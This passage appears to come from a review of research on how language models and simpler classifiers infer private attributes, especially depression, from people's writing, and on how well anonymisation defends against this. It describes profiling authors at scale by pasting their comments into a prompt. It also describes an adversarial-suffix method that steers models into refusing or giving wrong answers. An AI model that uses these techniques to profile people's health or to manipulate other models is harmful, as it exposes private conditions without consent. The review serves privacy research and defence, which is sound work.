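| --- | --- |
| Generalised anxiety | 0.21 |
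| Schizotypy (unusual beliefs and perceptions) | 0.19 |
| Depression | 0.16 |
| Social anxiety | 0.16 |
| Eating disorders | 0.12 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 0.12 |
| Apathy | 0.11 |
| Alcohol abuse | 0.04 |

The ninth questionnaire measured impulsivity, which the model couldn't predict. The model predicted anxiety slightly better than depression, partly because people with depression are much more likely than others to also have an anxiety disorder. A high score from this model is better evidence of some kind of distress than of depression.

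The model also predicted depression less accurately from tweets than age and gender did. The correlation was 0.16 using tweets, 0.20 using age and gender, and 0.22 using all three.

Other methods might predict depression scores more accurately from the tweets. Kelley and colleagues counted words in fixed categories such as negative emotion, and the average participant had written only 231 tweets. Among the quarter of participants with the most data, the model explained about 4% of the variation in depression scores, compared with 2.5% overall. The use of a questionnaire may also have limited accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.69 for models based on clinicians' diagnoses and 0.50 for those based on questionnaires, although the studies they averaged used other kinds of text.

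### From an accuracy figure to one person

The positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged person has the condition, depends on the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate. The share of the whole population that the model flags correctly is the sensitivity times the base rate. The share it flags wrongly is (1 − specificity) times (1 − base rate). The positive predictive value is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

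PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The AUC alone doesn't determine the sensitivity or the specificity, so the calculation needs an assumption about how the scores are distributed. A common one is the equal-variance normal model. It assumes that the scores of people with and without the condition form two bell curves of the same width, with centres d standard deviations apart. Then:

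AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because the AUC compares two random people, and the difference between their scores varies more than either score does.

An AUC of 0.69 gives d = 0.70, which means that people with the condition score 0.70 standard deviations higher on average than people without it. For a specificity of 90%, the cut-off must be 1.28 standard deviations above the average for people without the condition, which is 0.58 above the average for people with it. The sensitivity is therefore 28%, the share of people with the condition who score above the cut-off.

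Applied to 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom have depression, the model correctly flags 281 people and wrongly flags 900, so 24% of the flagged people have depression. It misses the other 719. Not being flagged therefore lowers a person's probability of having depression only slightly, from 10% to about 8%.

If only 1% of people have the condition, the model correctly flags 28 and wrongly flags 990, and the positive predictive value falls below 3%. The same calculation gives the following results for other AUCs at 90% specificity.

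| AUC | Sensitivity | PPV at a 10% base rate | PPV at a 1% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.58 | 16% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 0.69 | 28% | 24% | 2.8% |
| 0.79 | 44% | 33% | 4.3% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 49% | 7.9% |

The first three AUCs are for predicting psychoses, depression and pregnancy from Facebook posts, and the last is the highest for predicting lung cancer from search histories. The base rates are only illustrative. At a base rate of 10%, about half of the people flagged don't have the condition, even with an AUC of 0.95.

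Predictions can look more reliable when a study includes an unusually high share of people with the condition. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, one participant in six had depression. At that base rate, the positive predictive value would be 36%, compared with 24% at a base rate of 10%. The share was higher still in a study by Tieleman and colleagues, whose model estimates depression from conversations with a mental health chatbot. Of the users the model flagged, 91% scored above the PHQ-9 threshold, but flagging everyone would have been right about 80% of the time, because about 80% of all users in the test scored above it. With the same sensitivity (92%) and specificity (64%), the positive predictive value at a 10% base rate would be 22%.

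### How weak and false predictions can do harm

At a 10% base rate, a model with an AUC of 0.69 produces a list on which 24% of people have depression, 2.4 times the usual rate. A doctor would not treat someone for depression because of a 24% chance that they have it, but an advertiser only needs a list on which depression is more common than usual.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that it costs $1 to advertise to one person and that each person with depression who is reached brings in $6 on average. Advertising to everyone brings in 60 cents per person, a loss of 40 cents. Advertising only to the people the model flags brings in $1.43 per person, a profit of 43 cents, even though three-quarters of them don't have depression.

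An insurer could use the same list. If people with depression cost it an extra $5,000 a year on average, flagged people would cost about $780 more than unflagged people. If the insurer were free to do so, it could charge every flagged person the difference. Its prices would be accurate on average, but 900 of the 1,181 people paying extra wouldn't have depression. Kelley and colleagues mention drug advertisements and higher health insurance premiums as possible misuses of such models.

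Errors can do more harm when the decision is about one person. An employer with fifty good applicants loses little by rejecting the five with the highest scores for a predicted health condition, so even a weak prediction may influence the decision. The rejected applicants may never learn about their scores, in which case they can't correct them.

These errors may also be more common in some groups than in others. Black participants in the study by Rai and colleagues used "I" more than White participants, whether or not they were depressed. A model trained mostly on White users could treat that habit as a sign of depression and flag too many Black users. Rai and colleagues didn't test for this, but their results make it plausible. This is one reason to report a model's errors separately for each group.

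Analysing people's writing can also affect those who are never flagged. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* warns that people may change what they write if they think someone is analysing it. That could happen even if the analysis were worthless, as long as people believed it worked.

### Are these predictions too weak to threaten privacy?

Kelley and colleagues ask whether the privacy concerns about such models are overstated, and conclude that tweets can't support meaningful predictions about an individual's mental health. Their results are good evidence for that. With a correlation of 0.16, knowing the model's prediction narrows the range of a person's likely depression scores by only about 1%, which is too little to tell whether that person is depressed.

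Their results also suggest that tweets would add little for a company that already knows its customers' ages and genders. Suppose it tries to find the most depressed tenth of its customers by picking the tenth with the highest predicted scores. If predicted and actual scores are both normally distributed, about 17% of its picks would be correct using age and gender alone, and about 18% with tweets added. That gain is hardly worth the effort for an insurer, which usually knows a customer's age. The objection is also convincing for rare conditions, and for models that someone uses on a new platform or group without checking that they still work.

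It is less convincing when the text adds more to the demographic baseline, as Facebook posts did for depression in the hospital study. It also leaves out what someone with a very large amount of data can do. A platform can use a much stricter cut-off because even a small fraction of its users is a lot of people. Suppose a platform has 10 million users, a million of whom have depression, and applies the model with an AUC of 0.69 at a specificity of 99%. If the equal-variance normal model still holds for such extreme scores, the platform would flag about 142,000 people, and 37% of them would have depression. It would miss 95% of its depressed users but correctly identify about 52,000, who may never have told anyone.

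## How do language models infer private attributes, and does editing the text stop them?

Language models infer private attributes by connecting clues in a text to facts about the world, much as a well-informed reader would. Masking names and places removes some of the clues, but the models still guess correctly much of the time. Rewriting the text works better, but it changes what the person wrote, and models can still correctly guess roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the attributes. The main studies tested attributes such as age, location and income, but none tested health.

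### From a clue to a guess

To profile an author, someone pastes the author's writing into a prompt, and the model returns ranked guesses and reasons for them. Only the pasted text changes between authors, so a short program can repeat the process for thousands of people.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter complaining about a nasty intersection: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn." The comment doesn't name a place, but a hook turn, in which drivers turn right from the left-hand lane, is a Melbourne peculiarity. GPT-4 cited this when it identified the city.

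Some clues reveal more than one attribute. In another of their examples, a commenter remembers walking over to see the "left shark thing" live after final exams. Left shark was a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona. This places the commenter in Glendale in early 2015, and the exams suggest they were a student.

A footprint model could link "hook turn" to Melbourne only if enough people in its training data had used the phrase and given their location. A language model has learned the connection from the huge amount of text it was trained on, so it can use a clue that appears only once.

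### The 2023 Reddit study

Staab and colleagues tested nine language models on 520 real Reddit profiles, which contained 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. The researchers first spent about 112 hours labeling the profiles by hand. They recorded whichever of eight attributes they could infer, and rated how certain they were and how hard each attribute was to infer. They scored the models on the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain".

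GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%.

| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
| --- | --- |
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

Larger models did better than smaller ones. The smallest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, got 51% right and the largest got 66%. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the comments and found almost none, apart from a few common web links and quotations.

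Speed and cost may matter more than accuracy. The researchers estimate that a model infers these attributes about 240 times faster than a human reader, at about a hundredth of the cost. Before such models, a determined person could profile one Reddit user this way, but few could afford to profile a whole forum.

The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, who supplied the labels, about facts those readers could identify. With 520 people and eight attributes, there were 4,160 facts to find, and the researchers scored about a quarter of them. Guesses about the rest didn't affect the result. GPT-4 would probably be less accurate at guessing a random Reddit user's age or income.

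The choice of text also made the task easier. The researchers took the comments from 381 subreddits, Reddit's topic-based forums, that they considered likely to contain personal information. About a quarter of the labels were at the easiest of five difficulty levels, where the text often states the attribute directly, so the model had no need to infer it.

The readers could see which subreddit each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models saw only the comments. The readers needed the subreddit's name for 51 of the labels, and GPT-4 worked out many of those from the text alone. The paper also reports that GPT-4 beat all earlier methods on tweets from a research competition, where the labels didn't depend on what a reader could see.

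None of the eight attributes is health, though the paper mentions mental health status as something an attacker might infer. Adding health to the study would only partly fill the gap, because readers can label a condition only if they see signs of it. No reader would label someone as depressed for using "I" slightly more often than average. Such a study would never score that person, so it couldn't show whether a model had detected the depression.

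### Synthetic profiles and newer models

The researchers couldn't publish the real profiles without exposing the people in them. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) therefore built a substitute, SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. They used GPT-4 to invent 300 people, each described by the same eight attributes and a writing style. Language models then played these people in 103 simulated Reddit threads, writing 7,823 comments. The models were instructed to let the profiles show without stating the attributes. A human checked every label, and the researchers kept only those that matched the invented profile.

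Forty people who tried to tell the synthetic comments from genuine Reddit comments were right 51.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 inferred 76% of the attributes, the best result of 18 models but about ten percentage points below its score on the real profiles. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the lack of direct disclosures in the synthetic comments, since real users sometimes state their age and location. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that the synthetic users write fewer and much shorter posts than real ones, so a model has less text to infer from.

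Several teams have since run newer models on SynthPAI. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* used it to test defences, and measured accuracy on the unedited text for comparison. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare ways of inferring attributes, and the best score came from simply pasting the whole comment history into a prompt.

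| Study | Model | Attributes inferred correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yukhymenko and colleagues | GPT-4 | 76% |
| *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* | GPT-4o | 71% |
| *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% |
| Shen and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 89% |

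The table is not a reliable ranking of models. GPT-4o scored 71% in one study and 89% in another, so much of the variation must come from how the researchers ran the test. Khan and colleagues used a filtered set of 700 labels and accepted broader answers, such as the right country when the label was a city. AIMS's *SynthPAI*, a benchmark page from a Stanford laboratory, gives half marks for some answers. It lists the benchmark as not saturated, meaning models still have room to improve.

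All of these models are also at least a generation old. Yukhymenko and colleagues found that larger models within each family inferred more, so current models are probably at least as good as these, though we can't tell from the published scores how much better they might be.

Another weakness of SynthPAI is that language models wrote its comments. The clues therefore reflect how a language model portrays a 50-year-old nurse or a student on a low income, and they may be unusually easy for other language models to interpret. This would matter even more for health. A model told to write like someone with depression would probably mention sadness and poor sleep, but it might not reproduce the weak statistical signs found in real patients' posts.

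### Real comments with self-reported labels

The PANDORA dataset avoids some of these problems. It contains comments by real Reddit users, with labels taken from their flair, a short tag that users can display next to their name. The labels therefore don't depend on what a reader could work out from the comments.

Khan and colleagues selected 208 of these users, with an average of 450 comments each, and deleted comments that directly stated the user's age or sex. Given each user's whole history, GPT-4o got 92% of ages and sexes right. It returned no answer for seven users, some of whom had histories too long for it to process. This is probably the best evidence that language models can infer attributes people haven't stated in the text, but it covers only two attributes, and the scoring accepted approximate ages.

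*Hidden Signals in Language* tested how much simpler tools could infer from the same dataset. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted more than a million comments into embeddings and trained basic classifiers on them, an approach closer to a footprint model than to a prompted language model. They predicted gender, whether the person was from the US, whether they were under 25, and four personality traits. They measured how far the F1 score, averaged over the two possible answers, exceeded the score from always choosing the more common answer. The average gain was 0.25 for gender, 0.24 for age, and between 0.20 and 0.23 for the personality traits.

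Those gains are smaller than they sound. If the two groups are the same size, always guessing the same group scores 0.33, so a gain of 0.25 brings the score to about 0.58, compared with 0.50 for tossing a coin. The researchers had also picked combinations of subreddit and trait that looked promising in earlier runs, and some users stated the trait themselves, with phrases like "I'm a single male".

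A forum's topic is a poor predictor of what its users reveal about themselves. Posts in subreddits about feminism did not reveal gender especially well, and posts in one about a personality type were poor at revealing personality. A subreddit about basic income was the most revealing overall, perhaps because people there describe their jobs and plans.

Agarwalla and Sayer suggest that chatbots may make similar inferences internally. Their experiment shows that the comments contain some of the necessary information, but not that any chatbot uses it.

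### Deleting posts and masking names

Deleting the posts that give an attribute away offers some protection, but the remaining posts usually contain other clues to the same fact. Khan and colleagues tested this with a system that records which posts support each guess. On PANDORA, it typically cited only about 3% of a person's posts. They deleted the cited posts for 30 users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, then ran it again. It was still right 73% of the time, compared with 88% when they deleted the same number of random posts.

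Anonymisation software masks identifying details in the text. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial tool from Microsoft, which replaced every place, person, organisation, event, date, age and number it detected with asterisks, and even masked words such as "husband". GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%. On SynthPAI, GPT-4 still got about half of the locations right after the same treatment.

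Masking works best on disclosures. It cut GPT-4's accuracy from 85% to 44% on the easiest labels, but only from 78% to 64% on those of medium difficulty. The software detects names and numbers, so it would mask "Melbourne" but leave "hook turn", which also hints at the city.

### Rewriting by another model

A language model can edit the clues that masking misses. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) alternate between two models. One, the attacker, guesses the writer's attributes and explains which words led to each guess. The other makes those words vaguer or removes them. The attacker then tries again on the edited text, and the cycle repeats.

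The researchers tested this on 426 of the real Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 making the final guesses. GPT-4 was right 86.7% of the time on the unedited text, 66.3% after masking, 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting, and 41.6% after five. When a model rewrote the text without the attacker's explanations, GPT-4's accuracy after five rounds was about ten percentage points higher.

Part of the remaining accuracy comes from broad facts that are hard to hide. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 identified the writer's city only 1.3% of the time, but it still identified the country 46% of the time. Another part comes from stereotyping. When someone discusses shades of lipstick, a model that guesses "female" will usually be right, even if the writer has removed every direct reference to her sex. Staab and colleagues found that after rewriting, the attacker's correct guesses relied more on such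 associations and less on evidence in the text.

Editing also loses some of the original meaning. In the same study, 50 people compared edited texts with the originals. On a scale where 1 means the meaning is fully preserved, they rated the texts 0.79 after one round of rewriting, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. Masked texts scored only 0.47, because masking leaves sentences full of asterisks.

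Shen and colleagues compared five methods on SynthPAI, including plain paraphrasing, a method called RUPTA that is designed to preserve the text's usefulness, and their own method, IntentAnony. IntentAnony first infers what the author is trying to communicate, then keeps the clues that serve that purpose and edits the others.

| Method | Attributes still inferred | Meaning preserved (0 to 1) | Readability (0 to 1) |
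| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Masking | 50% | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrasing | 58% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| RUPTA | 47% | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| IntentAnony | 41% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Rewriting against an attacker | 33% | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Paraphrasing barely helps because it changes the wording but keeps the facts. Among the other rewriting methods, the one that hides the most private information also loses the most meaning. A method can also score well on average while removing details that matter to the writer. For example, replacing a restaurant's name with "a place in town" changes few words, but readers can no longer tell which restaurant the writer is recommending.

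### Making the model refuse

A model that refuses to guess reveals nothing, even when the text contains many clues, but the models in the 2023 study rarely refused. Google's refused most often, for about 11% of requests, and many of those refusals may have been reactions to sensitive topics in the comments, such as domestic violence.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* describes how authors can provoke a refusal themselves by combining two tools. The first, TRACE, rewrites the text much as the method above does, but also uses the internal workings of an open model to find the words that contribute most to a guess. The second, RPS, adds a string of characters to the end of the post. A program tries thousands of random changes to the string and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "I", followed by a word such as "cannot"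 or "apologize".

On several open models, the combination cut accuracy from around 50% to below 5%. The lower figure counts every refusal as a failed inference. If the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses, accuracy is between 13% and 16%.

These results probably overstate the protection an author gets in practice. The program needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible word, and the researchers could not see these for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against those models they could use only the rewriting, which left 24% to 42% of the attributes exposed, depending on the dataset and on which model did the rewriting. Some strings worked on open models other than the ones the researchers designed them for. But the attacker chooses the model, and could also delete a strange string of characters before pasting in the post.

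One open model, Qwen2.5, tended to answer even after starting to refuse, so the researchers designed strings that push it towards a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. Together with rewriting, these strings cut accuracy from 58% to about 5%. If applied to health, the same method could lead a model to infer an illness that the writer doesn't have.

### Can people spot the clues themselves?

Most people can't reliably tell what a model could infer from a text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed each of 240 Americans four short SynthPAI comments and asked which of the eight attributes a language model could infer from each. Every comment revealed one attribute, and participants identified it 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% expected from guessing. More than 60% recognised when a comment revealed location or relationship status, but only 21% recognised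 when one revealed occupation.

The researchers then told the participants which attribute each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment. The participants succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT with the same simple instructions. A privacy tool called Rescriber succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced personal details with placeholders and 12% when it made them more general, counting only the comments in which it found personal details. This was a hard test for Rescriber because its designers built it to remove stated details.

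One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz palace. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", but the location could still be inferred because few famous palaces have such a ghost. One participant hid the location better by writing about a "local ghost story spot", changing the monarch to a man and dropping the word "ornate".

Wang and colleagues analysed 124 of the rewrites to see which strategies worked. About 60% used paraphrasing, which succeeded least often, at 37%. Making the text ambiguous worked in 71% of cases, making a detail more general in 67%, and deleting it in 63%. The researchers picked similar numbers of successful and failed rewrites, so these percentages are useful only for comparing strategies. The figure for ambiguity comes from only 14 rewrites.

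People would probably do worse outside a study, where nobody tells them which attribute they are about to reveal. They may also have less reason to try, since 28% of the participants weren't concerned about any of the four inferences they saw. A chatbot could make hiding an attribute harder by steering the conversation towards more revealing questions.

### Why health signs survive editing

Masking software removes details that could identify a person, but signs of illness are mostly ordinary words. In the earlier example, "I wake at four most nights and I haven't wanted to see anyone since Christmas," a tool that masks times and dates would hide "four" and "Christmas" but leave the broken sleep and social withdrawal that suggest depression.

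Some tools leave such signs in place on purpose. *From Patient Burdens to User Agency* (2025) describes an anonymiser for online medical consultations that removes names, contact details, places and dates but keeps clinically relevant information because the doctor needs it. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026), which estimates the privacy risk of messages to language models, labels what people disclose about themselves but leaves out statements such as "I feel sad" or "I'm overwhelmed" unless the writer ties them to something diagnosable. That's sensible for a list of disclosures, but a tool that follows this rule will ignore many of the words that footprint models used to predict depression.

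Rewriting could remove a symptom, and a model playing the attacker could be prompted to look for signs of illness. Staab and colleagues name mental health status as an attribute for future research. But the symptom is often what the message is about. Someone asking a forum how to cope with waking at 4 a.m. can't make the sleep problem vague and still get useful advice, so IntentAnony would presumably keep it.

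Whether someone has a condition may also be harder to hide than their location. In one test of TRACE with an open model, rewriting cut accuracy on location from 74% to 7%, but accuracy on gender only from 79% to 53%. A model that has to guess has only two options for gender, compared with thousands for a city. Guessing works less well for a rare condition, because a random "yes" will usually be wrong, but a few remaining hints could still raise a model's estimate above the base rate.

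The weakest signs may be slight differences in hundreds of common words. If a model combines them, an editor would have to change the person's whole style to remove them. *I Am No One* (2026) tested this kind of rewriting, but it measured whether a program could still recognise the author, not whether it could infer their attributes. The F1 score for recognising the author fell from 0.66 to 0.26. A stricter method with a mathematical privacy guarantee cut it to 0.07, but the text became close to gibberish.

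## How accurately do language models infer health from everyday language?

Language models infer depression moderately well from text in which people describe their feelings or symptoms, but do little better than guessing when people talk about happier things. The AUC ranges from about 0.58 for stories of happy memories to 0.88 for a week of conversation with a mental health chatbot. Accuracy seems to depend more on the topic than on the model. Nearly all the evidence concerns mental health, and little of it comes from everyday text.

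### Private messages and everyday chats

In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) used private Instagram messages from 80 American adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts. The teenagers also filled in eight questionnaires about the previous month, on topics such as hostile treatment by peers, discrimination, sleep and whether they felt they belonged.

To keep the messages inside a secure system, the researchers tested ten models they could run themselves, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. In the most successful method, the model first listed ways people might express a questionnaire item in conversation, such as complaining about still being awake at a certain hour. A search program then found each teenager's messages that were most similar to those expressions, and the model used them to predict the teenager's questionnaire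 answers.

The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.38 for how often the teenagers discussed mental health online, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for hostile treatment by peers. For the other five questionnaires, including those on sleep disturbance and social support, no correlation exceeded 0.06.

The three successful predictions all concern events that leave a record in the messages. Even the correlation of 0.38 is weak evidence of health inference, because that questionnaire measures how much people talk about mental health, including their friends' problems. Sleep disturbance is the closest to a symptom, and the models failed to predict it. A message sent at 2 a.m. shows that a teenager was awake, but not that social media was keeping them awake. The researchers didn't ask the models to predict depression itself. The correlations are also imprecise because the study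 had only 80 people.

Ding and colleagues also show that predictions can look accurate on one measure and fail on another. Predictions of belonging scored about 75% on a scale where 100% is an exact match. But only 24% to 32% fell in the correct quarter of the questionnaire's range, and picking a quarter at random would be right 25% of the time. A model can do well on the first measure by giving everyone a middling score, which doesn't identify who feels isolated.

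Everyday conversations with ChatGPT aren't much more revealing, at least to a simple model. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected the chat histories of 766 adults who had completed the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts). The best classifier used the share of users' words in categories such as pronouns and anxiety. Its AUC for identifying people who scored 10 or more was 0.591. Of the people it flagged, 34% had such a score, compared with 25% of the whole sample. If 10% of people had such a score and the error rates stayed the same, about 14% of those flagged would have one.

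One likely reason is that most of these conversations weren't about mental health. Even among people who scored 10 or more, only 5.7% of conversations were. But the researchers got 0.591 using word counts, and a language model might do better with the same histories.

### One-minute diaries

Diaries contain more about feelings, but people can still choose what to talk about. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 American adults to record a one-minute video each day for two or three weeks. They asked participants to describe the day's most significant event, including who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Participants made about 15 recordings each on average, with an average length of 120 words, so the models had roughly 1,800 words per person.

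The researchers gave the transcripts, without any training examples, to OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 3, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They told each model to answer as if it were the participant and to rate five kinds of psychological problem from 0 to 100: negative affectivity (a tendency towards anxiety, sadness and similar emotions), detachment from people, impulsiveness, antagonism and anankastia (rigid self-control). They then averaged the six models' ratings.

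Participants also rated themselves every day on an 81-item questionnaire. The correlation between the models' ratings and participants' own averaged 0.42 across the five problems and was 0.61 for negative affectivity. These figures measure how well the models captured differences between people. The models were less accurate at tracking day-to-day changes within the same person, with an average correlation of 0.28.

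Ringwald and colleagues compare the average correlation of 0.42 with the agreement between people's own reports and those of others who know them, which earlier reviews put at 0.43 to 0.45. The comparison is fair, but the models had an advantage because participants filled in the questionnaire on the same days they recorded the diaries. When the researchers used a questionnaire completed before the diaries began, the average correlation fell to 0.28.

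A check against clinical interviews is more convincing, because the interviews also took place before the diaries. The models' ratings of negative affectivity correlated at 0.60 with the number of symptoms of depression, anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder that the interviewers had recorded. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, 39% of the people in the models' top tenth would also be in the interviews' top tenth, compared with 10% of people picked at random.

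With 108 people, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.71. The researchers also recruited people so that about half had received mental health treatment. Symptoms probably varied more among them than in the general population, and greater variation tends to raise a correlation.

It's less clear that the models distinguished one problem from another. Ringwald and colleagues argue that they did, because each rating best matched people's own daily rating of the same problem. But the models' rating of impulsiveness correlated at 0.32 with the interviewers' rating of impulsiveness and at 0.50 with symptoms of depression and anxiety. As with the footprint models, some of what the language models detected may have been general distress.

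### Happy and distressing memories

The effect of subject matter is easiest to see when researchers test one model on several kinds of text. For *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) recorded 3,699 people in South Korea describing a happy memory and a distressing one, and collected their PHQ-9 scores. They set aside data from 740 participants for testing. They also tested the models on recordings of people describing their daily stress and mood, and on the previously mentioned research interviews conducted by a virtual interviewer.

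The table shows how well GPT-4.1 identified people with a score of 10 or more when it had no training examples.

| Text | People | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A happy memory | 740 | 0.58 |
| A distressing memory | 740 | 0.69 |
| Both memories | 740 | 0.72 |
| Recordings about daily stress and mood | 265 | 0.78 |
| Research interviews | 189 | 0.88 |

The first three rows come from the same people, so differences between speakers can't explain why the distressing memory was more revealing. The last two rows come from other people and from texts about eight times as long, which gave the model more information. The interviews also contain explicit disclosures, such as whether a participant has been diagnosed with depression or is in therapy.

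A post about a family holiday probably resembles the happy memory more than the interview. If so, a chatbot asked to judge depression from a few such posts would probably do only slightly better than guessing. A long posting history would also contain some complaints and bad days, so it could reveal more.

### Talking to a mental health chatbot

Tieleman and colleagues studied 3,953 people who had come to a chatbot called Ash to talk about their mental health. All of them had completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation and sent or received at least ten messages in their first week.

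The researchers fine-tuned an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, on labelled examples and modified it to take a user's first week of messages and output a PHQ-9 score instead of text. Because few users had low scores, they added 2,413 people without questionnaire answers and estimated their scores with Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier versions of their own model.

On 422 users whom the model hadn't seen, its predictions were off by four points on average and correlated at 0.67 with the actual scores. The AUC for identifying scores of 10 or more was 0.88. That's far above the 0.591 for ordinary ChatGPT histories, but the studies differ in method as well as in text. The first used a language model with thousands of training examples, and the second counted words.

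The task is also easier because people who use a mental health chatbot often describe their mood, sleep and worries at length, and some presumably mention a diagnosis. The researchers don't report removing such statements. The model was therefore often told about the symptoms and only had to judge how severe they were. This ability is useful, but it is weak evidence of what a model could infer from an email to a colleague.

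The company that makes Ash funded the research. All seven researchers work for the company and own a stake in it, so they stand to gain if the method works. Neither the conversations nor the code is public, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

The most impressive figure, a positive predictive value of 91%, depends on how common the condition is among the chatbot's users. It would fall to about 22% at a base rate of 10%, as calculated earlier. Even that estimate assumes that the sensitivity and specificity hold for people who aren't seeking help, and the specificity is based on only 83 users who scored below 10.

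A stricter cut-off would make the model more useful to someone trying to identify individuals with depression. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance among people with and without depression, an AUC of 0.88 corresponds to a sensitivity of 51% at a specificity of 95%. At a 10% base rate, 53% of the people flagged would have depression, but the model would miss almost half of all people with the condition.

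The model also tended to predict scores near the middle of the scale. Of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms, it put only one in the correct severity band and rated ten as at least moderately depressed. Such overestimates would be common in the general population, where most people have few symptoms.

### Do language models beat trained classifiers?

The best evidence comes from giving footprint models and language models the same text from the same people. Moon and colleagues compared language models given no training examples, language models they had fine-tuned, and a classifier trained on embeddings. Like older footprint models, the embedding classifier learns from labelled people, but it uses embeddings instead of word counts and topics.

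Using both memories, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.76 for a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. The best model without training examples, GPT-4.5, reached 0.75. Fine-tuning made a much larger difference:

| Model | AUC without training examples | AUC after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
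| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The language models clearly beat the classifier only after they too were trained on data from thousands of people with known scores. A platform or health app maker might have such data, but a stranger using a chatbot usually doesn't.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o reached AUCs of only 0.58 and 0.59 from the happy memories alone, while the trained classifier reached 0.74. The classifier may have learned weak signs of depression that appear even when people describe something pleasant, like the slightly higher use of "I" in the umbrella example, or it may only have detected the speaker's age or sex. Until someone compares it with a demographic baseline, the gap is a reason to doubt that prompting a language model can replace training on real cases when the text contains no obvious signs.

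In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, Lho, Park and colleagues (2025) used unfinished sentences that 1,064 psychiatric patients at a hospital in Seoul had completed about themselves, their families and other people. A questionnaire measured the patients' depression. Using the sentences about the self, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5 reached AUCs of 0.71 to 0.73 without examples. The best classifier trained on embeddings reached 0.84, which at first seems to show a large advantage for training.

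Most of that gap probably comes from the form of the answers. The researchers told the language models to reply only with 1 or 0, while the classifier gave each patient a graded score. Yes-or-no answers can't rank two patients who both get a yes, so their AUC is the average of their sensitivity and specificity. GPT-4o's results imply a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 54%, which average to 0.72. Under the equal-variance normal model, a graded score with the same sensitivity and specificity at that cut-off would have an AUC of about 0.84, the same as the classifier's.

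Other measures support this explanation. GPT-4o classified 81% of patients correctly and the classifier 82%, but neither figure is impressive, because labelling every patient as depressed would have been correct for 76%. The 0.84 was also the best result from 12 classifiers, and the researchers tested them on only a fifth of the patients. When they showed GPT-4o four labelled examples, its AUC rose to 0.75.

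Studies of Reddit posts give mixed results. In *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025) asked GPT-5.5 to distinguish posts in mental health datasets from other posts. It scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on every measure, higher than all the trained classifiers. But the other posts came from two forums where people ask whether they behaved badly or confess to embarrassing mistakes, so a model could do very well just by recognising the topic. When the task was to sort posts into four levels of severity, the best trained classifier was right 58% of the time and clearly beat the models given no training examples.

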